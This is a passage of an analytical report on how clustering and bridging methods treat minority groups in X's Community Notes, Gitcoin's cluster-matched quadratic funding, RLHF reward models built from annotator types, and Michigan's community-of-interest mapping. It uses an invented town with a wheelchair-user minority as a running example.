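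*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) reports that contributors and notes became less divided after the bridging algorithm took effect in March 2022, with no change in the quality of notes. Bridging may well have encouraged people to write and reward fairer notes. But the rule that contributors must earn the right to write notes followed only six months later, so some of the apparent agreement may come from people in the minority learning to rate as the majority does.

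Other changes deal with speed and abuse. In February 2025, X began labelling a note "not helpful" if raters on both sides of the axis mostly rejected it (Community Notes documentation, 2025). BetaNews' *X uses ‘robustness update’ to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025) describes an update meant to detect suspicious rating activity. After criticism that notes appeared too slowly, X announced a pilot of a new way to combine scores in November 2025, according to *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025). Notes can also disappear after publication, because the algorithm recalculates their status as ratings arrive (*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, 2026).

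X now runs several models side by side, which is the change that matters most for minorities. One covers regions where the programme is well established, another adds newer regions, and others cover particular topics or groups of users defined by region, country or language. Each model has one axis, which can differ from model to model. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) distinguishes bridging methods that define their groups in advance from those that learn them from the data. X now does some of both, since it chooses the topics and regions but derives the axis within each from the ratings.

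Unlike the general model, a topic model for access notes could treat C's objection as a difference of viewpoint, because the main division within that topic would be between C and everyone else. The objection could then keep the misleading note hidden. According to Community Notes, the topic models also skip the check on raters, because that check removes too many ratings. But X builds each topic from a list of seed words, so C would get its own axis only if someone at the company had thought to make accessibility a topic.

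## Matched public funding: when being counted as one group costs money

Having its own topic model would help C keep a misleading note hidden, much as a recognised group could block a principle in Anthropic's experiment. In some public funding schemes, being recognised puts a group at a disadvantage, because a project gets less money if all its supporters belong to one group. These schemes are variants of *quadratic funding*, in which a sponsor tops up people's donations to public projects. The best-documented one ran on Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software and other public goods.

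### Quadratic funding and its weak point

In quadratic funding, which Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl's *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018) introduced, a project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions:

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

One donor who gives $10 produces a total of $10, with no subsidy. Ten donors who give $1 each produce a total of $100, of which the sponsor pays $90. Multiplying out the square shows that the subsidy is the sum of √(cᵢ × cⱼ) over all pairs of different donors, counted in both orders. A single donor makes no such pairs, while ten donors make 90, each adding $1 in this example.

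Donors to public goods tend to give too little because they bear the full cost of their gifts but share the benefits with everyone. The quadratic funding formula corrects this if donors care only about their own benefit and keep adjusting their gifts in response to one another's. Total funding then reaches the level that is best for all of them together.

It also rewards people for pretending to be many people. Someone with $10 and ten fake accounts, called *Sybils*, can collect the $90 subsidy alone. Real people can also collude, as Pasquini's *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) shows. Two project owners who each put $10 into their own project get no subsidy, but if each gives $5 to both projects, each project ends up with $20.

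Gitcoin has a fixed pool for each funding round, usually $50,000 to $200,000, and scales all the subsidies to fit it. A project that inflates its subsidy therefore takes money from other projects.

This can happen without fraud. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, argue that the formula overfunds projects when donors also care about one another's benefit. In their example, one project benefits two people, and another benefits one person whose many friends donate for that person's sake. As the number of friends grows, nearly the whole pool goes to the second project.

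### Pooling donations before taking the root

Cluster matching sorts donors into clusters and adds up each cluster's donations to a project before taking the square root. The table shows the effect on ten donors who give $1 each.

| Grouping of the ten donors | Calculation | Total | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent donors | (10 × √1)² | $100 | $90 |
| Two clusters of five | (√5 + √5)² | $20 | $10 |
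| Clusters of nine and one | (√9 + √1)² | $16 | $6 |
| One cluster | (√10)² | $10 | $0 |

When the clusters give equal amounts, the total is the money donated multiplied by the number of clusters.

Suppose C's ten members each give $1 towards the library's wheelchair ramp. The ramp receives a $90 subsidy if they are counted as individuals, but none if they are counted as one cluster. With C counted as one cluster, an eleventh member's dollar would add no subsidy, while a dollar from someone in A would add $6.32. If the algorithm mistakenly split C into two halves, the ten members' donations would receive a $10 subsidy.

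C also does better when the software separates it from its allies. If ten members of A also give $1 each, the ramp gets $40 when A and C are in separate clusters, but only $20 when they share one. C therefore benefits most when its members look different both from its allies and from one another.

In *Beyond Collusion Resistance* (2022), Miller, Weyl and Erichsen found that this simple version, an earlier proposal, did not meet their definition of collusion resistance. They proposed *connection-oriented cluster matching*, which also accounts for ties between clusters. They summarise this work in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding* (2023).

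### How Gitcoin defined its clusters

Gitcoin first used the simple version in its eighteenth series of rounds, GG18, in 2023. *Ratify the Results of GG18*, the proposal to approve the payouts, explains that donors shared a cluster if they had supported exactly the same projects. The four main rounds had $1.1 million in matching money.

Miller, Weyl and Kanich describe the security flaw that led Gitcoin to drop this rule. One small extra donation could move someone into a different cluster. Four other projects allow sixteen combinations of extra donations, so C's ten members could each choose a different combination and raise the ramp's total from $10 to $100. If each extra donation had to meet GG18's $1 minimum, the ten would spend $14 in total.

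Gitcoin also considered public records of event attendance and organisation membership, but only about 20% of donors had any. It chose to treat each project as a group. Everyone who donates to a project belongs to its group, with a weight equal to the share of their donations that went to it. Miller and colleagues suggest that a firm could use its departments as groups, and a city could use its neighbourhoods or tax brackets.

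Their published formula goes through every pair of groups, g and h. It adds up the donations to a project from people in g but not h, multiplying each by the donor's weight in g, and does the same for people in h but not g. The subsidy is

Σ √(donations from g only × donations from h only),

with the sum running over all pairs in both orders. A pair adds nothing unless people on both sides donated.

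When the groups are the projects themselves, a project can get no subsidy however many donors it has. Everyone who donates to the ramp belongs to the ramp's group, so any pair that includes that group has no ramp donors on the other side. If C's members support nothing else, the ramp gets no subsidy. If five of the ten members also give $1 each to a bus shelter and the other five give $1 each to a playground, the ramp gets a $5 subsidy. If all ten choose the bus shelter, the ramp gets no subsidy.

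The weights make token donations much less useful than in GG18. If C's members gave only ten cents to the bus shelter or the playground, the ramp's subsidy would be 91 cents instead of $5.

Gitcoin has used several versions of the connection-oriented method. In one early version, the groups overlapped so much that the method often took the square root of every donation twice, and it spread the money very evenly. The designers gave up some of its mathematical guarantees to let popular projects stand out more. *Updates to Cluster Mapping / Matching!* describes another version, which defines a donor's similarity to a cluster as the chance that a random walk ends there. The walk goes from the donor to one of their clusters, then to someone in that cluster, then to one of that person's clusters, with larger weights making a step more likely. Projects with many similar donors get less.

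### Which projects gained and lost

The *Allo Builders Advancement Round Retrospective* compares the two methods for a $25,000 pool in GG22, with 333 contributors. These are some of the largest changes:

| Project | Quadratic funding | Cluster matching | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source Observer | $872 | $2,447 | +181% |
| 1Hive Gardens | $946 | $2,061 | +118% |
| Karma GAP | $993 | $2,060 | +107% |
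| VoiceDeck | $5,000 | $3,138 | −37% |
| Giveth | $4,110 | $2,078 | −49% |
| Allo Hacker Abode | $1,723 | $612 | −64% |

The organisers attribute the losses of Giveth and VoiceDeck to donors who supported only one project. The three winners had donors with more varied connections. But a project's results can change from round to round. In GG20, Giveth had been among the top five in its category for matching money per donor, and one commenter suspected favouritism because Giveth received so much with so few donors.

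*GG20 Program Round Matching Results* says that cluster matching also tends to unintentionally move money from the top projects to smaller ones. WalletX complained that it had the most donors and the most donations in its round but came second in matching. Joel Miller, who developed the method, replied that it "tends to give single-issue voters less sway". But raw donor counts can mislead, because a separate filter had excluded 42% of participating wallets as probable Sybils.

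Joel_m and umarkhaneth report in *Our Sybil Resistance Strategy for GG20* that cluster matching redistributed about 180,000 DAI, a currency pegged to the dollar, in GG19. A Gitcoin team member had rated each project's legitimacy from 1 to 5, and the money tended to move towards projects with higher ratings. This is weak evidence of better results, since the two writers themselves call the ratings "hand-wavey".

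### Coordinated donors or real communities

The sharpest complaints came from projects that had brought new people to Gitcoin. Blocktrend, a Taiwanese news outlet, reports that Nawonmesh, a project in rural India, lost 87% of its matching money in GG18. Blocktrend confuses cluster matching with the filter for fake accounts, so the filter may have caused some of the loss. Another grantee, whose funding fell by 74%, asked in the GG18 thread, "What is wrong with they voted only for us?"

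That grantee had told supporters that more donors would mean more money, because the introductory video did not cover clusters. Another participant in the thread objected that Gitcoin should have announced the rule before the round. That seems right whatever the method's merits, because people could not have known that bringing in a loyal community would add so little funding.

Some round organisers reached similar conclusions. Gitcoin's *GG21 OpenCivics Collaborative Research Round Retrospective* (2024) says cluster matching "unintentionally penalized" projects that had mobilised their own donors. The organisers used an equal blend of cluster matching and ordinary quadratic funding instead. The organisers of the climate round, whose participants formed a close-knit community, used the same blend, according to Gitcoin's *GG21 CCN Climate Solutions Round Retrospective* (2024). They found that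 cluster matching flattened the results and discouraged projects from promoting themselves, but they had also heard that ordinary quadratic funding was a popularity contest.

Gitcoin's *WTF is Cluster Matching QF* gives the example of four employees whose company tells them to donate to the same project. They are real people, but their agreement is weaker evidence of the project's value than agreement among four strangers would be. The designers argue that the formula cannot distinguish good cooperation from bad collusion, so it should discount both and give more to projects that bring different groups together. They do not claim that communities do anything wrong by supporting their own projects.

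Blocktrend defends the method on the grounds that English-language projects can always attract more supporters than Chinese-language ones, so counting communities instead of people could help the smaller language. This only works if the Chinese-speaking donors also support other projects, as many of Blocktrend's readers apparently did.

The designers' argument is strongest when people donate for one another's sake, since this is what makes quadratic funding overfund a project. It is weaker for the ramp, because C's members may each donate in order to enter the library themselves. If so, they are the self-interested donors for whom the original formula works best. They give to the same project because they share a need, but nobody can tell from the donation records that they aren't doing friends a favour. Support from many groups is good evidence that a project has broad benefits, but it doesn't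 reliably show how much the project matters to the people who need it.

Miller, Weyl and Kanich tested their method in simulations with 25 donors in five groups. It produced more total benefit than quadratic funding when donors cared about one another. But the good appealed on average to at least four of the five groups, so the simulations didn't test a project that only one group needs. They also interviewed eight volunteer round managers, who all thought the method distributed money better. Half worried that it gave people less reason to take part, and one pointed out that it penalises donors who independently reach the same conclusion. One of the researchers had worked part-time for Gitcoin.

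### Donating differently to change clusters

Cluster matching makes fake accounts less profitable. Joel_m and umarkhaneth used donation data from a round with about 4,000 donors to simulate each project's ten largest donors splitting their money among up to 100 accounts each. Under cluster matching, even 1,000 new accounts gained a project at most 0.2 percentage points of the funding. They warn that other ways of splitting donations might gain more.

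They also argue that no formula based only on donations can remove the incentive to split a donation among fake donors without removing the subsidy. If splitting never increases the subsidy, Alice and Bob can get no more than one person, Charlie, would get for making both their donations. The same reasoning applies to Charlie and the next donor, and so on until only one donor is left. A single donor attracts no subsidy, so the whole group gets none either.

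Real donors can also change their clusters by donating to other projects. The OpenCivics organisers considered telling people who strongly preferred one project to make a small donation to another so that their main donation would count. A reply in *GIV-Earth Round Results & Wrap-up* (2024) suggests that project owners encourage supporters to back other projects they care about, which would make their donation patterns more likely to be "unique". Gitcoin's *Leveling the Field* (2024) also advises projects to find donors who will support several projects, and warns organisers against using the method in tight-knit groups.

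This advice may lead people to discover projects they like, as some round managers hoped. It also makes the clusters a poorer guide to who is independent, since a donor may give to many projects only because someone has explained the formula. A grantee in the GG18 thread noticed that teams active on Gitcoin's radio show had done better than expected, perhaps because they had donated to so many projects. Newcomers are less likely to know the rule, and some would lose donors by following it. Nawonmesh said its supporters would not donate at all if it asked them to donate to other projects as well.

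## Training AI models on clusters of annotators

Gitcoin's donors could change their clusters once they knew the rule, but the *annotators* who compare chatbots' answers or label texts for AI training cannot, because researchers group them after their work is done. Several methods divide annotators into hidden types, train on each type's data separately and then combine the results. The number of types therefore helps determine whose preferences affect the finished model.

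### One reward for everyone

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common way of training chatbots, annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A *reward model* learns to give each answer a score, its reward, that predicts these choices. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, is

P(answer 1 preferred) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards. Equal rewards predict an even split, and a lead of 2.2 predicts that 90% will choose the first answer. Software adjusts the reward model until the choices people actually made are as probable as possible. The chatbot then learns to give answers with high rewards, minus a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour. A number β sets the strength of the penalty.

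The formula has no term for who made each choice. Suppose the hundred residents of the invented town compare two answers about whether the library is accessible. The first is yes, because it has a lift, and the second is a warning about the front steps. Everyone in A and B prefers the first answer and all ten members of C prefer the second, so the reward model scores the first 2.2 higher. That summarises the votes correctly, but training then exaggerates the majority's lead. If the original chatbot gave both answers equally often, the ideal trained one gives the first 9^(1/β) times as often as the second, or about 3.5 billion times as often when β is 0.1.

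Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, tested how well a single reward model predicts a minority's preferences. They used GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups with different preferences, varied the ratio between the groups and checked how often the model predicted each group's choices.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
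| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Even when the majority outnumbers the minority by only two to one, the model predicts the minority's choices slightly worse than a coin toss would. Chakraborty and colleagues also proved that the gap between the shared reward and a group's own reward has a minimum size, which grows as the group gets smaller or its preferences become more distinctive.

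A single reward also doesn't capture how strongly people feel. Suppose 90 people slightly prefer the first answer, by 0.5 on the reward scale, and ten strongly prefer the second, by 10. On average, the second answer is better by 0.55. But under the formula, about 56% of choices will go to the first, the same share as if everyone preferred it by 0.24. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons when people's preferences differ. It also analyses *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The result follows the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks an option by how often voters prefer it to the alternatives, regardless of how strongly they prefer it.

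### Sorting annotators into hidden types

Mixture methods assume that each annotator belongs to one of k hidden types, each with its own reward. The types resemble the hidden classes of latent class analysis, but here the model for each type has to score free text. Chakraborty and colleagues find them in four steps:

1. Choose k and start with k different reward models.
2. For each annotator, calculate how probable all their choices are under each reward model, and assign them to the model that makes those choices most probable.
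3. Retrain each reward model on the comparisons of the annotators assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.

This is close to k-means, with reward models in place of cluster centres. It works best when each annotator has made many comparisons. If one reward model gives each of an annotator's choices a probability of 0.7 and another gives them 0.5, a single comparison favours the first model by only 1.4 to 1. Twenty comparisons favour it by more than 800 to 1.

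In the main test, Chakraborty and colleagues mixed 60 simulated annotators from two equal groups and set the number of clusters, k, to 2. After the fourth round, the algorithm had assigned every annotator to the correct group. This shows that the procedure can recover two distinct groups when the number of groups is given in advance, which is easier than finding out how many types a real population contains.

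### The worst-off group depends on k

Developers still have to train one chatbot using several reward models. Chakraborty and colleagues use a *max-min* rule, based on the egalitarian idea that a society should do as well as possible by its worst-off members. In each round of training, the software calculates the average reward the current chatbot earns from each type. It then updates the chatbot to increase the reward from the type with the lowest average, which may change from round to round.

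On the three datasets, the max-min chatbot beat the original model in 54.5% to 60% of comparisons for every group. Chatbots trained on a single reward from data with a ten-to-one majority won only about 45% to 46% for the minority. But the max-min chatbot appears to have learned from evenly balanced groups, so it is fairer to compare it with a chatbot trained on a single reward from balanced data. In that comparison, the max-min chatbot's win rate was 2 to 8 percentage points higher for the second group in each dataset. GPT-4 judged the answers, and there were only 50 test prompts.

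The rule protects only the types the algorithm has found. Suppose a half-trained chatbot earns an average reward of 8 from A, 6 from B and 1 from C. With k=3, C is worst off and the next update serves C. With k=2, A and C would share a reward of roughly 6.8, so B is worst off and the next update serves B. The chatbot can then keep improving for the worst-off type without ever correcting its answer about the library steps. If k is too high, two careless annotators could form a type with the lowest reward, and the rule would put them ahead of the other 98 people.

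Wu and Bodhwani note in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) that, under equal weights, splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence. Max-min avoids this because splitting a type into two identical ones doesn't change the lowest reward. A split can matter only if it reveals different rewards, such as separating C from A.

It is also hard to tell which type is "worst off", because the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards. Adding 10 to every reward for one type leaves all its predicted choices unchanged, but can stop it from being the worst off. Comparing types requires a common zero point, which can't be determined from the annotators' choices. With a poor zero point, the algorithm could find C and still rank it as well served.

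### How researchers choose the number of types

In *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026) clustered annotators who disagreed about which tweets were sexist, with 348 annotators of English tweets and 390 of Spanish ones. They described each annotator by three features: how often the person answered yes, how often they agreed with the majority, and the entropy of their answers, which is highest when someone says yes and no equally often. To choose the number of clusters, k, they ran k-means with every k from 2 to 20.

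For English, the silhouette score was highest at three clusters, whose members on average called 22%, 44% and 64% of tweets sexist. For Spanish, two clusters scored highest, at 0.465, but Mohammadi and colleagues used three, which scored 0.349. With two clusters, one contained annotators who called anywhere from 7% to 89% of tweets sexist. Adding a third cut the average gap between an annotator's rate and their cluster's from 9.9 to 5.9 percentage points. Each of the three clusters had at least 17% of the annotators, and the number of clusters matched the English setup. Four clusters scored slightly higher than three, at 0.355, but two of the four had almost the same rate.

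These are good reasons for a study that wants to represent different thresholds for sexism. The choice of features probably also contributed to the odd two-cluster result that Mohammadi and colleagues overrode. Entropy is the same for someone who says yes 10% of the time and someone who says yes 90% of the time, so including it makes opposite annotators look more alike. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that entropy depends entirely on the yes rate and adds no separate information.

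They then trained one AI model on each cluster and let the three models vote. In English, a cluster of 49 people therefore had one vote, the same as a cluster of 224. When they used DPO to train each model only on its own cluster's side of disputed tweets, the models exaggerated their clusters' tendencies. The strictest English cluster labeled 63.5% of tweets "yes" on average, but its model labeled 95.3% "yes". The most lenient cluster's model labeled 1.5% "yes", compared with 21.5% for its annotators. The vote still matched the majority label on 86.6% of tweets, so the overall score did not show how badly two of the models represented their clusters. The exaggeration mostly disappeared when they added examples on which the clusters agreed. Even so, a cluster's "majority" on a given tweet was often one person's opinion.

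In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) cluster annotators by how often each pair agree on the texts both have labelled. They set k, the number of clusters, to the smallest number of labels that any text received, rather than searching for a value. They prefer an odd k to reduce ties when the clusters later vote. Their 40 datasets cover sentiment, emotion and hate speech in 18 languages. Wherever they needed to cluster the annotators, they used three clusters, except in Hausa, where they used five. They used three for both the 82 annotators who labelled emotion in English and the 11 who labelled sentiment in Nigerian Pidgin.

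This rule is easy to apply, but it ties the number of recognised viewpoints to the labelling budget. If a project pays for five labels per text instead of three, it can recognise two more groups among the same people. Belay and colleagues' results don't show whether three is enough. They used clustering on 15 datasets, and in 11 of them a vote among separate models for each cluster scored higher than a model trained on majority labels. But the score measures how well the vote predicts the majority label, so a method could score well and still represent minorities poorly.

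### Demographic labels and recorded behaviour

Grouping annotators by age, gender or ethnicity instead would give each group a recognisable meaning. Mohammadi and colleagues found no significant association between their English clusters and any single demographic trait they tested. This is evidence against using demographic groups for this task, but it is only weak evidence about combinations of traits or about questions that affect one community directly. In the town, researchers could identify C from a record of who uses a wheelchair, even if the annotation task never mentioned access.

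Vitsakis, Parekh and Konstas (2024), in *Voices in a Crowd*, looked for groups without giving their models any demographic information. They trained models to predict how each annotator would label each text, such as whether a sentence from a news article was biased. They then clustered the models' internal representations (embeddings) of the annotator–text pairs and checked the annotators' demographics afterwards. Because each embedding represented a pair, one person could appear in several clusters.

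Some of the clusters looked meaningful. In data about global warming, one cluster was 66% Republican, compared with 21% of the dataset, and people with higher degrees were also strongly overrepresented in it. Its members agreed more often with technical statements that other clusters answered neutrally. Grouping people only by party would have missed this minority within a minority.

The number of clusters was much less reliable. On the media-bias data, Vitsakis and colleagues tried six kinds of model, each with three ways of handling the embedding, and chose the number of clusters by silhouette score. The same annotations produced from 5 to 19 clusters. Half of the 18 combinations ended at 19, which suggests that the search may have reached its upper limit. Depending on the combination, between 0% and 36.8% of the clusters had a political make-up clearly different from the dataset's. In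 the global-warming data, the method could not separate the 4% of annotators whose political affiliation was "other" from the rest.

Wu and Bodhwani warn that a hidden component can predict people's choices well without matching any stable community. They suggest checking whether it reappears when the data are resampled, whether it predicts answers to new questions, and whether it adds anything to simple descriptors or a few earlier answers. They also want people to confirm any label researchers give a component. These checks would help separate real groups from quirks of an embedding, but a small group such as C could fail them because there is too little data.

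### When comparisons cannot reveal the groups

More data of the same kind may not help either. In *MoPLEx*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial test in which the correct groups were known. Each answer was a list of numbers, and each group of annotators ranked answers by the number at a different position in the list. For example, the first group prefers [3, 1, 2] to [1, 2, 3] because 3 is larger than 1, while the second group prefers [1, 2, 3] because 2 is larger than 1. They trained a small language model to recover the groups from rankings of two to eight answers.

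With three or four types, pairwise comparisons gave an accuracy close to random guessing, about one in three or one in four, even with 100,000 of them. Longer rankings let the model recover the types. Li and colleagues explain the difference with four answers, A, B, C and D (not the town's blocs), and two equally large types:

| | First type's ranking | Second type's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| True types | A, B, C, D | B, A, D, C |
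| False types | A, B, D, C | B, A, C, D |

In both rows, half the people put A above B, half put C above D, and everyone puts A and B above C and D. The rows differ only in whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D. Someone who ranks just two or three of the answers can't reveal both preferences, so the two rows produce the same data. Rankings of all four answers would distinguish the rows because they show both preferences for each person.

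Li and colleagues give a general version of this result. When people rank m answers and there are k types, some sets of types, though not necessarily all, are impossible to tell apart if m is at most 2k − 1. Two types can therefore require rankings of at least four answers, three types six, and four types eight. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes related work by Chidambaram and colleagues, who argue that choices between two answers can mix up the preferences of different subpopulations and recommend asking people to rank three answers or give other richer feedback.

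Chakraborty and colleagues recovered two groups perfectly from pairwise comparisons, which seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' result. This is probably because Chakraborty and colleagues pooled all of an annotator's comparisons before assigning that person to a type, whereas Li and colleagues assign each ranking separately. If the same person compares A with B and later C with D, a record of who made each choice links the two comparisons. Annotator identifiers may therefore be as useful as longer rankings, provided that each person makes enough comparisons.

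Li and colleagues' solution is to lengthen the rankings with extra answers from the untrained language model, all placed below the answers that people ranked. On data with four known types, this assigned 70.9% of rankings to the correct type, compared with about 27% for three methods based on pairs. With twelve types, it assigned 57.1% correctly, compared with 18% to 20%. Nobody had ranked the extra answers, so the method assumes that people would like them less. This is usually reasonable, since more than 81% scored below the existing answers when Li and colleagues checked them with trained ranking models. But it may fail for a minority whose preferred answer was missing from the original set. In the data with four types, the types were also criteria such as honesty and helpfulness, not groups of people.

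Forcing people to choose between two answers also makes their disagreement hard to interpret. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) asks whether disagreement in such data reflects lasting differences between people, answers that a two-way choice hides, or both. An even split can come from two groups with firm, opposing preferences or from people with no preference. A "no preference" button would help distinguish these cases, and would be much easier to add than rankings of eight answers.

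### Answers that are too alike

Annotators also can't reveal a preference for an answer they never see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested how much this matters with 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and chose between four answers to each. The researchers had selected two of the answers to represent opposing values and a third to represent a balance between them. Most prompts concerned the division between secular and traditional values or between self-expression and economic and physical security.

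People in all five countries varied widely along both divisions, but 21 leading language models did not. In English, the models' answers leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. Annotators usually choose between several answers that a model has produced independently. On average, only 15% of sets of four such answers contained one that leaned towards traditional values, and 30% contained one that leaned towards security. If someone who has suffered a loss would like a religious answer and all four are secular, they can't express that preference by choosing between them.

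Zhang and colleagues tried to train models towards each of the four values. When they trained on independently produced answers, the fine-tuned models won little more than half of comparisons with the original model, even when the answers came from 21 different models. They next asked one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and models fine-tuned on the new data won roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. Another language model chose the preferred answers in this experiment, so the results test whether the data contain the differences between values but don't measure whether people liked the fine-tuned models' answers.

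They used this approach to collect the Community Alignment dataset, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, and at least ten people judged the same answers for each of 2,582 prompts. These repeated judgements make it easier to tell types apart. But the language model still determines which values count as diverse, and its four answers about the library might all leave out the steps.

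### Matching disagreement without finding groups

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, do not try to recover the hidden groups. They argue that people's preferences change with context and that people who share every recorded trait can still disagree. Their method needs neither annotator identifiers nor predefined groups. It learns several weighted reward models and aims to match their disagreement to that of the annotators. If 70% of annotators prefer one answer to another, reward models with 70% of the total weight should score that answer higher. The *calibration error* is the average squared difference between the two shares.

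Perfect calibration is computationally hard to find, even for a single prompt, but an approximate solution needs few reward models. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number required for an error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε, regardless of the number of annotators. They train one reward model on the shares of people who preferred each answer, train the next on the errors that remain, and then readjust the weights. On four datasets, two to four reward models usually had a lower error than any single reward model that always picks a winner could achieve, and the gains tapered off at about six models.

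A set of rewards can have a small average error and still leave out a minority. Suppose the town compares answers to eight questions about transport and two about access, and the blocs divide as before. A single reward that matches the majority on every question has an error of 0.13. Adding a second reward for B, with 40% of the weight, reproduces the 60–40 split on transport exactly. If both rewards go against C's view on access, the error is 0.002, even though that view has no weight. A third reward, with 10% of the weight, would remove the remaining error, but a designer looking at the average would have little reason to add it.

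Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove outliers with a limited loss of calibration. Outliers are reward models that disagree with the population much more often than the best single reward model does. Removing them is meant to exclude views that most people would strongly reject. On the mixed questions, the procedure would keep C's reward model, since it disagrees with a random resident half the time, as B's does. If every question concerned access, C's would disagree 90% of the time and the majority's only 10%, so the procedure could remove C's.

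Designers must also decide how to use several rewards. They can train a separate chatbot on each one, then show users a range of answers, let users choose a chatbot, or have the system pick a chatbot at random according to the weights. Random choice suits story writing better than questions about access. Even with perfect weights, a wheelchair user who asked about the library would be told about the steps only one time in ten. Showing both answers would be far more useful and would not depend on C's share of the population.

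Halpern and colleagues accept that matching public opinion may be the wrong goal on highly contested subjects, where they often prefer a neutral answer or a refusal. Their guarantee also covers only pairs of answers. A set of rewards can match every pairwise split and still give the wrong number of people who would put a given answer first among five. They conclude that correcting this would require people to rank larger sets of answers or pick their favourites from them.

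## Michigan's redistricting commission: communities mapped by residents and clustered by a laboratory

To help a commission of ordinary citizens draw Michigan's electoral districts, a laboratory at Tufts University grouped residents in 2021 by the places they had drawn on a map. The earlier groupings in this report compared people by what they chose, rated or paid for.

*Aggregating Community Maps* (Chambers, Duchin and colleagues, 2022) defines a *community of interest* as a group of people who share an area and some attribute that bears on policy or representation. Farm towns or people living near a polluted river could qualify. If a district line splits such a group, its members may become a small part of two electorates instead of a large part of one. At least two dozen states refer to these communities in their constitutions or laws.

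In November 2018, 61% of Michigan voters approved a constitutional amendment that took redistricting away from the legislature. It gave the job to a commission of 13 randomly selected voters, with four Democrats, four Republicans and five people from neither party (Voters Not Politicians Education Fund and MGGG Redistricting Lab, *MICRC Evaluation Report*, 2024). The amendment ranks the criteria the commission must follow: equal population and federal law come first, then contiguity, then a duty to reflect the state's "diverse population and communities of interest". Partisan fairness and county boundaries rank lower.

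The criterion suits a reform meant to keep politicians out of redistricting, because it gives the commission non-partisan reasons for its lines. For example, testimony about the communities around Lake St. Clair supported a boundary in the state Senate map. Under the amendment, communities may share culture, history or economic interests, but ties to a party, incumbent or candidate don't count. The amendment doesn't define communities any further, so the commission asked residents where theirs were.

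### From 1,225 areas to 36 clusters

The Michigan Department of State hired the MGGG Redistricting Lab to build a website where anyone could paint an area on a map and describe it. The instructions were loose, and some people painted a neighbourhood while others painted a pair of counties. One person described a community as farms and small towns, "NOT the Lansing area". According to the lab's slides, *COI collection and aggregation in Michigan*, the public mapped 1,225 areas. Together they covered the whole state, so any set of districts had to split some of them.

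To group the areas, the lab measured how far apart they were by counting the steps from one census block group to the next. Block groups are small areas with broadly similar populations, so counting them makes distances in the city and the countryside more comparable than counting miles, since a mile in Detroit takes in many more people than a mile of forest.

The lab then compared each pair of areas by *modified Hausdorff distance*. For every block group in the first area, the software counts the steps to the nearest block group in the second and averages the counts. It then does the same from the second area to the first and keeps the larger average.

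Suppose twelve block groups lie in a row. One resident paints a region covering block groups 1 to 10, another paints a neighbourhood inside it, 9 and 10, and a third paints the neighbourhood next door, 11 and 12. The average distance from the inner neighbourhood to the region is 0, because every block group in the neighbourhood is also in the region. From the region to the neighbourhood, the first eight block groups are between eight steps and one step away, and the average over all ten is 3.6. The distance between the two maps is the larger average, 3.6. The distance between the two neighbourhoods is only 1.5, although they share no block groups.

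A neighbourhood can thus count as closer to the one next door than to a region that contains it. Chambers and colleagues consider this reasonable, and it helps to group areas of similar size. But the measure does not reflect whether residents of neighbouring areas want to be associated with each other.

The 1,225 areas form 749,700 pairs. The lab used complete linkage, which merges clusters step by step, as single linkage does, but measures the distance between two clusters by their most distant areas instead of their nearest. An exact copy of a map merges with the original immediately and doesn't affect later mergers, so a campaign can't change the clusters just by sending the same map a hundred times.

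The lab also had to decide when to stop merging clusters. *COI Clusters for Michigan* (MGGG Redistricting Lab and OPEN-Maps Coalition, 2021), its report to the commission, states that "the resolution of clustering is a choice". The lab aimed for 24 to 36 clusters, preferred to limit the number based on very few maps, and settled on 36 because commissioners could manage that many. More clusters would have overwhelmed them and left less testimony behind each one, while fewer would have been sprawling and lacked clear themes.

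This is unusually frank, and the reason is a good one for a reading aid, but it has little to do with how many communities Michigan contains. The state House has 110 districts, so the average cluster had to represent the communities of about three districts.

The lab tested the clusters by repeating the procedure on 50 random samples, each with 90% of the maps. The new clusters generally differed from the originals by about one block group, in a state 86 block groups across, so the result doesn't depend on a few submissions. Chambers and colleagues left open how much it depends on the number of clusters, which matters more to a small community that could be merged with a larger one.

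### Two communities on the same land

People in the same place may want different things, so the lab split some clusters again by theme. Text-sorting software did this poorly, largely because it grouped the descriptions by place names, so about a dozen people read the submissions and attached labels such as "agriculture", "policing" and "religion".

The similarity of two submissions was the number of labels they shared divided by the number of different labels they had between them. If one had agriculture, environment and recreation, and the other had agriculture and religion, they shared one of four labels and scored 0.25. An algorithm then moved submissions at random between two or three groups, favouring moves that brought together submissions with similar labels and nearby locations.

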